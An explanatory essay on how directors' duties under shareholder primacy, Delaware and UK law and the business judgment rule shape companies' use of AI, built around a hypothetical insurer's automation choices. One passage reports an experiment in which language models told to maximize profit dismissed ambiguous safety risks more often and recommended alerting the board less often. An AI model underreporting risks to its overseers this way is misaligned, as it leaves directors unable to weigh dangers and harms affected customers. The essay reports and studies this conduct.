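# How shareholder primacy and fiduciary duty shape what companies ask AI to do

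## Companies as users of AI, and whom their directors answer to

Companies use AI to write marketing copy, sort customer queries, produce software and manage supply chains. The people who run a company have legal duties when they decide how much to use AI. Those duties bear on the old question of whose interests a company should serve.

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, but human beings have to act for it. Shareholders put up money in return for shares, which entitle them to whatever remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. They elect a board of directors, which sets strategy and appoints the senior managers who run the business from day to day. Employees work under contracts with the company. In a family firm, one person may be shareholder, director and manager at once. A large listed company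 may have thousands of shareholders, and its directors control money that mostly belongs to other people.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully when managing someone else's affairs. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and to use reasonable skill and diligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. In Britain and other common-law countries, loyalty includes a duty to act in the company's best interests. That phrase leaves much room for interpretation, because a company has no welfare apart from that of the people connected with it.

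The dominant view in those countries is shareholder primacy, which holds that directors should run the company for the financial benefit of its shareholders, while contracts and regulation protect everyone else. The rival stakeholder model covers any arrangement in which a company's decision-makers must or may also serve employees, customers or others for their own sake. Scholars have argued over the two since the early 1930s.

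*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a comparative study of common-law countries, treats the adoption of AI as part of the board's responsibility for strategy. By the study's account, a board that automates to cut costs and improve financial results acts in line with shareholder primacy. Employees who lose their jobs have to look outside company law for protection, which may be limited. The study cites an Irish case about a TikTok employee whose monitoring role an AI tool was to take over. Under that case, replacement by AI does not in itself make a dismissal unfair if the employer chose people for redundancy by a fair process.

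### AI services and the people who request them

Directors' duties matter for AI only if the people in charge of a company also determine what its AI systems do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, implies that they largely do. Drexler argued for thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than as a single agent with aims of its own. Each service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a requester, who supplies the goal.

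Drexler's main example is translation, in which a system takes in text and returns text. A better system would draw on more knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, but it would use that knowledge only to translate, and its task would still end with the last sentence. Gathering money or computing power, or protecting its own existence, would waste resources that the task needs, so developers who optimize for quality and low cost would tend to remove such behavior. Drexler extended this reasoning to much larger jobs such as cancer research, which divides into many bounded tasks and in which people can choose among the plans that AI systems propose.

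If this is right, the requester's goals decide what the systems are for. Drexler drew that conclusion himself. He thought his analysis made the question of what AI might choose to do look relatively tractable, and brought the question of what people might choose to do with it to the fore. Many writers on AI risk had feared that advanced systems would try to acquire resources and preserve themselves whatever their final goal. Drexler thought bounded services had no use for such aims, but that the organizations using the services might well pursue them "hotly". For example, a board might order a claims-processing system to gain market share, even though the system itself has no such aim. Drexler listed "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations" among the dangers.

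AI systems act on request by default, but they can depart from that default. Drexler warned in 2019 that linked services might develop agent-like behavior nobody intended, and that people might deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. He maintains in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, his central claim that AI systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. He also grants that they can and do behave in goal-directed ways, partly because they learn from text about goal-directed people. A requester's legal duties explain less of a system's behavior as it more often pursues goals the requester never asked for.

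### Why economies have served people at all

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies give people what they want. When a customer buys a cup of coffee, the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it act mostly out of self-interest. She gets her coffee because she has money to spend, which she has mainly because she can do useful work. The paper puts consumer spending at about 70 percent of US output and labor's share of output at about 60 percent. People therefore stand on both sides of most transactions, as workers and as consumers. They also steer the economy on purpose, through strikes and boycotts for example, but Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to an unplanned dependence. Firms need workers, and the wages they pay let households decide what is worthwhile for firms to make.

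AI could weaken that dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. A technology that competes with people across nearly all cognitive work would leave them little other work to move into. Each firm would have reason to adopt it, because AI systems are cheap to copy, work without rest and are subject to fewer rules and taxes than employees. A firm that held back could also lose business to rivals. Wages would then fall as a share of income. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, household spending power would fall too, and what ordinary people want would have less influence on what companies produce.

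Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer in absolute terms, as owners of capital or through government payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-driven activity raises the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford basic goods.

Under shareholder primacy, a company is run for its shareholders, but it has had to hire people and sell to people to make money, so a duty owed only to shareholders could still benefit many others. If the company no longer needs to hire, the same duty benefits fewer people, even though the law hasn't changed.

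How far the argument holds is uncertain. The labor share of US output stayed near 60 percent for over a century, despite a great deal of mechanization. That record supports the view that the link between production and wages is sturdy, so the argument by Kulveit and colleagues depends on AI differing in kind from earlier machines. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but omits feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People who expect to lose by a technology organize against it, and governments and firms respond. His criticism does not refute the economic mechanism, but it makes it much less likely that the process would continue unchecked.

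Drexler and Kulveit and colleagues also disagree about who will make companies' decisions. Drexler expected competition to push companies to hand fast, tactical decisions to AI, but he expected people to keep control of strategy. He argued that strategy depends less on speed, that a system able to make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options, and that senior people will want to keep their authority. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that let AI handle investment and the allocation of resources. If Drexler is right, directors with legal duties will remain in charge, and the content of those duties will matter a great deal. If he is wrong, the duties will still bind directors, but directors will make fewer of the decisions. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about the extreme case, in which machines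 run companies from top to bottom.

### Profit, payout and accumulation

Seeking profit, paying it out and accumulating capital are things a company can do separately, though critics of corporate AI often treat them as one. A company seeks profit when it tries to take in more than it spends. It pays profit out when it sends the money to shareholders, as dividends or by buying back their shares. It accumulates capital when it instead uses profit to acquire more productive capital, such as machinery, software, data centers and other businesses.

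A company can pursue only profit and still accumulate nothing if it pays all of that profit out to shareholders. Money that goes to higher wages or lower prices never becomes profit. Accumulation need not harm anyone, and an insurer that spends its profit on a better flood model may serve its customers well. Accumulation becomes worrying in the conditions Kulveit and colleagues describe, where capital increasingly serves to produce more capital and fewer people have enough income to create demand for anything else.

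Evidence about one of these is therefore weak evidence about another. A company that replaces staff with AI to raise its profit has shown that it seeks profit, but not what it will do with the money. Its shareholders may well prefer to receive it as cash.

### The claim in five links

The strongest version of the claim being tested is that directors' legal duties steer companies' use of AI toward accumulation and away from what people need. It depends on five links, each of which can fail.

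1. **Legal duty.** The law requires directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. This fails where the law lets directors give weight to other interests, or where courts leave their choices alone.
2. **Board objective.** The board adopts profit or the share price as its aim because of that duty. This fails if directors use their freedom differently. It also fails if they pursue profit for other reasons, such as their own pay or pressure from competitors, because a change in the duty would then change little.
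3. **Managers' targets.** The board's aim reaches managers as figures they must hit. This fails if the targets track something else, such as how many customers renew.
4. **Instruction to the AI.** Managers pass the aim on to AI systems, and the systems act on it. This fails if the instruction describes only a narrow task, or if the system's behavior hardly changes in response.
5. **Use of the profit.** The company puts the resulting profit into more productive capital. This fails if it pays the money out.

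A chain of this kind is less likely to hold than any single link in it. If each link had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. These odds are only an illustration, and a moderate version of the claim could be true even if they were right, since a duty might influence companies' choices without dictating them.

Experiments can test the fourth link directly. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight language models documents from a fictional manufacturer that contained ambiguous signs of a safety or compliance problem. When instructed to maximize profitability, the models dismissed the risk more often, by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to alert the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent, which also matters for the second link because directors cannot weigh a risk that nobody reports to them. However, three of the eight models barely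 changed their answers. The study also deliberately used borderline cases; when the danger was plain, every model raised the alarm regardless of its instructions. The link can therefore hold, but its strength depends on the model and on how ambiguous the facts are.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer has 3,000 employees, 400 of whom handle claims. Its board has three options.

| Option | What the insurer does | The 400 claims handlers | Saving per year |
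|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lets AI settle claims | Lose their jobs | $30 million |
| B | Gives handlers AI assistance and pays claims faster | Keep their jobs | $12 million |
| C | Waits a year | No change yet | None yet |

Option A removes about 13 percent of the workforce and saves $75,000 per job removed. It saves $18 million a year more than Option B, not counting any customers the insurer might gain by paying claims faster or any lawsuits it might face over claims the AI wrongly refuses. If such effects together favored Option B by more than $18 million a year, B would be the better choice even for a board that cared only about shareholders. Option C gives up as much as $30 million to spend a year watching how the technology performs elsewhere, which could be worthwhile. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that markets may punish a company for adopting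 AI too early as well as for waiting too long.

The full claim holds only if events at the insurer run roughly as follows. The directors believe the law obliges them to favor shareholders, so they aim to lower costs. The head of claims receives a target for the cost of each claim. The insurer instructs its AI system to settle every claim for the least the policy allows, and spends the $30 million on further automation or on buying a competitor.

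Changing any step would change the outcome. The board might choose Option A and pay out the whole $30 million as dividends, some of it to pension funds whose members will spend it in retirement. The handlers would still lose their jobs, but the insurer would accumulate nothing. Or the board might choose Option B, keep all 400 handlers, and accumulate by putting the $12 million into new software.

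## What directors' duties tell a board to pursue

British and American law both make shareholders' benefit the goal of an ordinary business company, and both leave directors wide freedom in how to reach it. The exact terms affect when a board may keep employees whom AI could replace more cheaply. Parliament sets those terms in Britain, while in the United States they come mostly from the courts of the state where a company incorporates. Companies have preferred Delaware for over a century, but the best-known American statement of directors' duties comes from Michigan.

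### Dodge v. Ford

American law students usually first learn about directors' duties from *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court case. In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, and brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10 percent. The company had earned almost $60 million in the past year and held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. It had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911, on top of a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year, but Ford then stopped the special dividends.

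Ford wanted to use the money to roughly double the main factory, build a smelter on the River Rouge so that the company could make its own iron, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. He said his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. The Dodges sued to stop the expansion and to make the company pay shareholders at least three-quarters of its cash surplus.

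The trial judge ordered a dividend of about $19.3 million, prohibited the smelter and forbade the company to add to its fixed assets. The Michigan Supreme Court lifted both prohibitions but upheld the dividend, largely because the company had more cash than its plans required. It could have paid for all of the planned spending, about $24.2 million, at once and still had nearly $30 million left, with more cash arriving every day from car sales. The court deferred to management on the expansion because judges "are not business experts" and the company's record suggested that its managers had that expertise.

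The opinion is famous for a more general statement, that companies of this kind exist "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." The court said directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. It left them broad discretion, including over wages, working hours and the prices customers pay. It also accepted incidental spending on employees' welfare, such as a hospital for their use, but objected to a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense.

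The result in Dodge v. Ford fits poorly with the idea that shareholder primacy leads to accumulation. Ford wanted to use profit to expand the company's productive capital, citing the welfare of workers and the public. The shareholders who sued him wanted the profit paid out in cash. The court ordered the company to pay out part of it and let the company invest the rest.

Lawyers disagree about how much the sentence on profit counts as precedent. Later courts have to follow only the reasoning that a decision needed, and this decision may not have needed a theory of corporate purpose. Michigan courts could already order a dividend when directors withheld surplus cash so unreasonably that they breached their duty of good faith to shareholders, and neither side disputed that rule. The court found that the company should have paid a large dividend even assuming that the expansion served shareholders.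 Rhee (2023) writes that the court "gratuitously remarked" on the purpose of corporations. The legal scholar Lynn Stout objected in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) that the case concerned a controlling owner's treatment of a minority in a company with few shareholders. There is some support for her reading in the opinion, which refers to the duties that directors owe to "protesting, minority stockholders."

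Ford's motives are also less clear than in the legend. In his written answer to the suit, he defended the price cuts and the expansion as good for the company and its shareholders, and pointed out that annual price cuts had made the company rich. Roe (2021) adds that Ford Motor had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for the River Rouge works, which would be an ordinary business reason for the plan. But on the witness stand, Ford gave the impression that he thought the company had made too much money. Kawaguchi quotes the legal scholar Todd Henderson, who ranks Ford's performance "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant."

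Delaware's courts have since set out much the same goal as Dodge in more authoritative decisions, so doubts about Dodge as precedent matter less.

### Revlon and the sale of a company

Delaware law pushes directors hardest toward shareholders' financial interest when a company is for sale. The rule comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon Inc v MacAndrews And Forbes Holdings Inc* (1986).

In August 1985 Pantry Pride offered $47.50 a share for the cosmetics maker Revlon, against the wishes of Revlon's board. Among other defensive measures, the board bought back 10 million Revlon shares, paying mainly with notes, a form of debt. The notes came with restrictions on further borrowing and asset sales. Pantry Pride kept raising its bid, and in October the board agreed to sell to an investment firm, Forstmann Little, and to waive those restrictions. The price of the notes fell from around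 100 to 87.50, and their holders threatened to sue.

Forstmann then offered $57.25 a share, against $56.25 from Pantry Pride, and agreed to support the value of the notes. In return, the board promised not to deal with any other bidder. It also agreed that if a rival acquired 40 percent of Revlon's shares, Forstmann could buy two Revlon divisions for $100 million to $175 million less than Revlon's own bankers thought they were worth. Pantry Pride went to court and raised its bid to $58, on condition that the court blocked those terms.

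The court blocked them. It approved of the board's earlier resistance because the directors had good grounds for thinking the first bids were too low. But once a break-up of the company had become inevitable, the directors were "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders." The noteholders were entitled only to the rights in their contracts. Outside an auction, a board may consider other groups as long as shareholders benefit in some rationally related way, but during an auction it may not favor those groups at the expense of the price. *Revlon Duties* (2022), a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker that was updated in June 2026, describes the duty as taking reasonable steps to get the best price available.

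This rule could decide whether the hypothetical insurer's 400 claims handlers keep their jobs. Suppose the insurer is being sold for cash. One bidder plans to let AI settle claims (Option A), and another plans to keep the handlers and give them AI assistance (Option B). Option A saves $18 million a year more than Option B, which is worth $180 million to a bidder that values savings at ten times their annual amount. The bidder planning Option A can therefore afford to pay more, and a Delaware board could not reject its higher offer to save the handlers' jobs. The same directors could have chosen Option B a year earlier, when nobody was bidding.

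### eBay v. Newmark

Craigslist runs a website for classified advertisements, most of them free. Its directors, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, together owned a large majority of the shares. eBay bought 28.4 percent in 2004 and later launched a competing site. In January 2008 the two directors responded with three measures:

- They staggered the elections to the board, so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director.
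- They offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the first chance to buy its stock. Both of them accepted and eBay did not, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9 percent.
- They adopted a "poison pill," a plan that lets shareholders buy new stock almost for nothing if someone acquires more shares than the plan allows. It made it hard for eBay to sell its stake as a single block.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as protection for craigslist's public-service culture. They feared that after their deaths their heirs would sell to eBay, which would try to make more money from the site. The Delaware court rejected this defense in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The judge admired their wish to serve communities but held that, because they had formed a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.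 "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, he canceled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand.

The decision is narrower than that quotation suggests. Courts review poison pills more strictly than ordinary business decisions, and the judge also found that the two men's real aim was to punish eBay. He did not tell craigslist to charge for its advertisements, and he noted that the two men, as majority owners, could keep its culture for as long as they held control. He added that in an ordinary case the court would not question a rational judgment that higher pay, charitable gifts or a particular culture ultimately helps shareholders.

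Ford and the craigslist directors got into trouble partly because they were so frank about their motives. In Delaware, a director can safely justify generous service by saying that it keeps customers loyal, but not by saying that shareholders have made enough money, even if the company would be run the same way in either case.

In a much-quoted passage from *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court said that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else." But Hobby Lobby was a family company whose owners agreed about its religious aims. The craigslist judge had similarly said that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected. *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (Lipton, 2025) quotes Delaware decisions that treat stockholders' interests as the corporation's purpose and everyone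 else's as a means to it.

### Section 172 of the Companies Act

Britain put its answer in section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*. A director must act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole." In most companies the members are the shareholders. In doing so the director must "have regard" to six matters in particular:

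- the likely long-term consequences of a decision
- the interests of employees
- relationships with suppliers, customers and others
- the effect on the community and the environment
- the company's reputation for high standards of conduct
- fairness between its members

The explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* call this principle "enlightened shareholder value" and add that the list is not exhaustive.

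Directors must aim to benefit the members, and must consider the six matters when deciding how to do so. A board that plans to automate claims handling must therefore consider what will happen to the handlers, but it may still dismiss them. The handlers also can't easily complain that the board gave them too little thought, because the duty isn't owed to them. *Guidance on Directors' Duties* (2018), from GC100, an association of senior company lawyers, explains that directors owe it to the company, not to shareholders or other stakeholders.

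Section 172 also has two qualifications. If a company has purposes other than its members' benefit, directors must promote those purposes instead. In certain circumstances, chiefly when a company is close to insolvency, other legal rules require directors to weigh creditors' interests too.

### Four ways of writing the duty

In *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, compares section 172 with its counterparts in other countries. She sorts the statutes of common-law countries into four models and asks how far each allows for employees' interests when a board adopts AI.

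| Model | Countries | What the board may or must do when AI would displace employees |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | Australia, Ireland, South Africa | May consider employees, though the statute does not mention them |
| Enlightened shareholder value | United Kingdom | Must consider employees when judging what will benefit shareholders |
| Stakeholder-friendly | Canada, New Zealand | May consider employees, with express permission in the statute |
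| Stakeholder value | India | Must act in the interests of employees as well as shareholders, with no stated order of priority |

These legal models differ less in practice than in name. New Zealand's Supreme Court had read the country's older statute as allowing directors to look beyond profit, even though it did not mention employees. New Zealand then added express permission, which its government now proposes to remove as perhaps unnecessary. Ahern thinks a United Kingdom board would probably be safe if its meeting minutes showed even the most cursory consideration of employees' interests.

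India's statute differs most from the others. Directors there must serve the interests of employees and the community as well as those of the company and its shareholders, and they must also protect the environment. An Indian board could therefore keep the 400 handlers for their own sake, without having to argue that shareholders would gain. The statute provides no rule for resolving conflicts between these interests, so the directors must decide.

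Ahern finds that employees in most of these countries have no direct right to enforce whatever the statute gives them. South Africa is an exception. Its statute on directors' duties does not mention employees, but its company law lets trade unions bring claims on a company's behalf. Such a claim would still be hard to win, because courts are reluctant to second-guess business decisions.

### The case for and against shareholder primacy

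Whether the law should favor shareholders is a separate question from whether it does. The economist Milton Friedman gave the most famous defense of favoring them in a 1970 essay. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Shareholder Primacy* (Lipton, 2019) quotes his reasoning that an executive works for the owners of the business and should run it as they wish, which will "generally" mean making as much money as possible within the basic rules of society. Friedman therefore based the duty to seek profit on an assumption about what owners want.

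Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman made the broader case in *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001) that, although employees, customers and neighbors matter, contracts and regulation protect them better than directors' duties can. On this view, a company that sells dangerous products or mistreats its staff will lose customers and employees and pay fines, so directors who care only about profit still have reason to behave well. They also thought that disputes over how to share out wealth belong in elections and legislatures, where the public has a say.

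The most practical defense of shareholder primacy is accountability. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued that a duty to many groups would free directors from control without helping those groups much. Shareholder returns are a fairly clear measure of failure, but a director who must balance employees, customers and communities can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever group gained from it. Directors would still have strong reasons to please shareholders and few to please anyone else. Bebchuk and Tallarita therefore expected section 172 to produce much the same results as plain shareholder primacy.

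AI could weaken the part of this defense that relies on contracts. A claims handler can bargain for better terms because the insurer would lose something if she left. If software can do her job, she has little bargaining power, and regulation has to provide most of the protection. Defenders can answer that this calls for better employment law, redundancy pay or taxes rather than a new duty for directors. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on governments acting in time and on companies not using their political influence to stop them.

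Criticism of shareholder primacy dates to 1932, when the Harvard law professor E. Merrick Dodd argued that a business has a social service to perform as well as a profit to make, and that its managers could properly accept responsibilities to employees and the public. He was replying to Adolf Berle's view that managers hold their powers in trust for shareholders. Berle responded that if managers stopped answering to shareholders before anyone had worked out enforceable duties to others, they would answer to nobody. Bebchuk and Tallarita later made a similar argument.

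In 1999, Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout made a more economic criticism of shareholder primacy. They argued that a company's success depends on a team whose members contribute things that are hard to take elsewhere, such as years spent learning one firm's systems. No contract can specify in advance how to share the rewards, so the members hand control to a board, which should mediate neutrally among them rather than act as the shareholders' agent.

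The argument applies well to some AI projects. Ahern describes how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to replace 45 call-center workers with a chatbot. One of them, a long-serving employee, had spent years helping to train it. Her contract paid her for her time, but probably not for the value of a system that could do her job. Under Blair and Stout's theory, the board should take that contribution into account.

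The theory's weak point is its reliance on the board to mediate between shareholders and other groups, because in Britain and the United States shareholders alone normally elect the board. German law gives employees of large companies seats on supervisory boards, which fits the theory better.

Stout also argued, most fully in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), that American law does not require directors to maximize shareholder value, because courts almost never interfere with their decisions. She was largely right about enforcement, but her claim about what the law tells directors to pursue is harder to maintain after *eBay v. Newmark*. Lipton's 2019 article reports that most commentators would accept shareholder primacy as a description of the law, either formally or in practice. Lipton adds that beliefs about corporate purpose affect directors psychologically, though the effects are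 hard to measure. Even a duty that courts rarely enforce could therefore influence how a board thinks about automation.

### Benefit corporations

Founders and shareholders can choose a different goal for their company. Many American states offer the benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors must weigh social aims alongside profit. Delaware introduced its version in 2013, three years after the craigslist decision. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. In Britain, section 172 allows for companies with purposes other than their members' benefit.

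An insurer organized this way could openly choose to keep its claims handlers because losing their jobs would hurt them. But mainly founders and shareholders have the power to choose this form, and employees usually have no vote. Stockholders are also the ones who can sue to enforce the balance. Shareholder primacy is therefore only a default in company law, but workers have little power to change it.

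### Which option the duty favors

The hypothetical insurer could lawfully choose any of its three options under each of Ahern's models, and under Delaware law as long as it was not for sale. The duty restricts the directors' reasons more than their decision. A Delaware board may choose Option B because it expects faster payments to attract customers, but not if it admits that shareholders will be worse off and that it accepts this.

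A board that takes the duty seriously will still lean toward Option A if it considers only what it can easily measure. The benefits that could outweigh A's extra $18 million a year, such as customer loyalty and a better reputation, are harder to estimate. Replacing staff can also create costs. The Commonwealth Bank reversed its plan to cut the 45 jobs and acknowledged mistakes in how it respected and supported staff. But one case is weak evidence about whether such costs would reach $18 million a year at the insurer.

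Lawyers often say that directors should pursue *long-term* value, but whether that favors Option B depends on the forecast. Suppose that faster payments bring in no extra profit in the first year, $4 million in the second, $8 million in the third, and so on. Option B's annual profit would overtake A's annual saving in the sixth year, and its total would catch up after ten years, before adjusting for money being worth more now than later. A board would choose A if it looked five years ahead and B if it looked fifteen years ahead. If faster payments attracted no new customers, A would be better over any period.

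Ahern points out that companies often adopt AI to survive in a changing market, so a British board can also defend replacing workers as protecting the company's long-term success. The law doesn't specify how many years ahead directors should look or how optimistic they should be about customer loyalty.

It is also unclear whose view of the long term should count. Lipton's 2019 article discusses PLX Technology, a company in which the investment fund Potomac Capital Partners bought a stake in 2013. Potomac promised shareholders a quick sale, while the existing board offered a plan for long-term improvement. Holders of 70 percent of the stock, including Potomac's own 9.4 percent, voted for Potomac's board candidates, and PLX later agreed to a sale at $6.50 a share. A Delaware judge found that Potomac's representative on the board had breached his duty, partly because the fund wanted fast profits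 at the expense of long-term wealth.

Lipton finds this curious, because the shareholders had just voted for the faster route. Real shareholders may need their money soon, hold ethical views or own shares in competing companies, but judges usually imagine a shareholder who wants only the long-term wealth of this one company. If the insurer's shareholders elected directors who promised Option A and an immediate saving, a board that preferred Option B would have to decide whether to serve the real shareholders or the imagined one.

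## How the business judgment rule protects a board's choices about AI

Whichever shareholders the insurer's directors chose to serve, a court would almost certainly leave their decision alone. Company law sets a demanding standard of conduct for directors, made up of the duties of care and loyalty, but when somebody sues, judges apply a standard of review that is much easier to meet. A Delaware director should take the care that a prudent person would, for example, but a court will usually step in only for gross negligence, meaning something close to recklessness.

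Courts defer to boards partly because judges see a decision only after it has gone wrong, when the risks look more obvious than they did at the time. Shareholders also want directors to take some risks, which directors would avoid if they could lose their savings over any failure. Germany has a similar rule in its company statute, and British courts defer to boards in much the same way without a formal rule.

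### The rule step by step

The business judgment rule is a presumption that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A Delaware lawsuit over a board's decision runs roughly as follows:

1. A shareholder sues on the company's behalf, in what lawyers call a derivative suit. Normally the board decides whether the company sues anyone, so the shareholder must first show that at least half of the directors could not judge the claim impartially. Employees and customers cannot bring such a suit.
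2. The court presumes that the directors acted properly. To rebut the presumption, the shareholder has to allege specific facts showing that they had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves.
3. If the presumption stands, the court upholds any decision that has a rational business purpose. It does not ask whether the decision was wise.
4. If the presumption falls, the directors have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company, both in its terms and in how they reached it. That is hard, but they can still win.
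5. If the directors lose, the company's charter may still spare them from paying damages.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, with almost nothing in writing. The legislature responded the next year with section 102(b)(7) of the state's company statute, which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness. Such a clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law, and a court can still block a deal before it closes.

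A ruling from August 2026 shows how far these clauses protect directors. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026), a shareholder alleged that the chief executive of Whole Earth Brands leaked confidential information to his father's company, which then made an offer for Whole Earth. The board discovered the leak and he eventually resigned as chief executive, but he stayed on as a director, regained access to confidential papers and leaked again. The judge thought the board's failure to stop him could amount to gross negligence. She still dismissed the claims against most of the directors, because the charter protected them from liability for carelessness and their failed attempts to contain him did not suggest bad faith.

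### The insurer's three options in court

Suppose the insurer is a Delaware company with such a clause in its charter, and none of its directors has a stake in the AI supplier. Before deciding, the directors read a report on the system's error rate and compared all three options.

| Option | What a shareholder might complain about | Why the complaint would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI settles claims | The AI refuses valid claims, and the lawsuits cost more than the $30 million saved | The directors knew about the risk and judged the saving worth it |
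| B: Handlers get AI assistance | The company gives up $18 million a year | Faster payments could plausibly attract and keep customers |
| C: Wait a year | The company gives up as much as $30 million | Watching how the technology performs elsewhere is a rational reason to wait |

The rule therefore protects the board whichever option it picks, but different facts could remove that protection. If most of the directors owned shares in the AI supplier, they might have to prove that the contract was fair to the insurer. If the directors told managers to have the system refuse claims that the directors knew were valid, they could be breaking insurance law, and the rule does not protect directors who knowingly break the law. The rule also covers a decision to wait, but not a failure to consider the matter, because the board has then made no judgment for a court to respect.

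A harder case is a board that picks Option A because an AI system recommended it, when no director can explain the recommendation. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that judges defer to directors on the assumption that the directors made the decision themselves. They think deference remains justified if AI informs human judgment, but that if AI replaces it, the rule protects "not discretion, but abdication." They also worry that the documentation the European Union's AI Act requires could become a substitute for thinking about the systems.

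Courts may not adopt their argument about what would justify deference. Directors have long relied on specialists whose work they could not check, and Delaware's statute protects them if they do so in good faith and choose the specialists with reasonable care. A court might treat an AI recommendation like an engineer's report, or it might decide that software doesn't count as an adviser under the statute.

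### The duty to monitor

Besides making decisions, directors must oversee what the company does, a duty named after the *Caremark* case (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about legal compliance. He also called a claim that they had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory" on which a shareholder might hope to win, as *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes.

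The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it. The court treated both failures as disloyalty rather than carelessness, so charter clauses can't excuse them. But a shareholder has to prove bad faith, and the bank's directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system.

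*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the board's duty of oversight look stronger. Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Food safety was the company's most important legal risk, yet the board had no committee responsible for it and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' case go ahead.

Shareholders have sued Boeing's directors over this duty twice. The first suit followed the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, survived a motion to dismiss and ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. The second followed an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024 during which a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet. Shareholders alleged that the board had ignored warnings about manufacturing and set production targets the company could not meet safely.

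Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the second suit on August 13, 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) reports that, since the crashes, the board had set up a safety committee of independent directors and managers had begun reporting on safety at every board meeting. The shareholders argued that those reports were warnings the board had ignored. Zurn replied that this argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She also held that a warning counts only if it is similar enough to the harm that follows, and that even gross negligence does not breach the oversight duty.

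In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley stress Zurn's distinction between obeying the law and taking business risks. Boeing had adjusted or delayed its production targets as conditions changed, which supported the presumption of good faith. Their firm represented Boeing, and most published commentary on such rulings comes from firms that advise boards. But their reading fits the earlier cases, in which the outcome for directors depended on whether they had a working system for hearing bad news.

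Directors' duty of oversight still has some force. In February 2026 a Delaware judge held that ignoring clear signs of sexual misconduct at work could breach it, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). Yehonatan Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors, which went to trial in July 2025, was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to get that far. The directors later agreed to settle for $190 million.

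Settling claims correctly is probably as central to the insurer as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board that chose Option A would be wise to ask for regular reports on wrongly refused claims. If the reports showed a 2 percent error rate and managers were working to reduce it, the directors would be safe from an oversight claim even if the errors hurt many customers. If the directors never asked for such reports, their position would be closer to that of Blue Bell's board.

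### Oversight of AI in the courts

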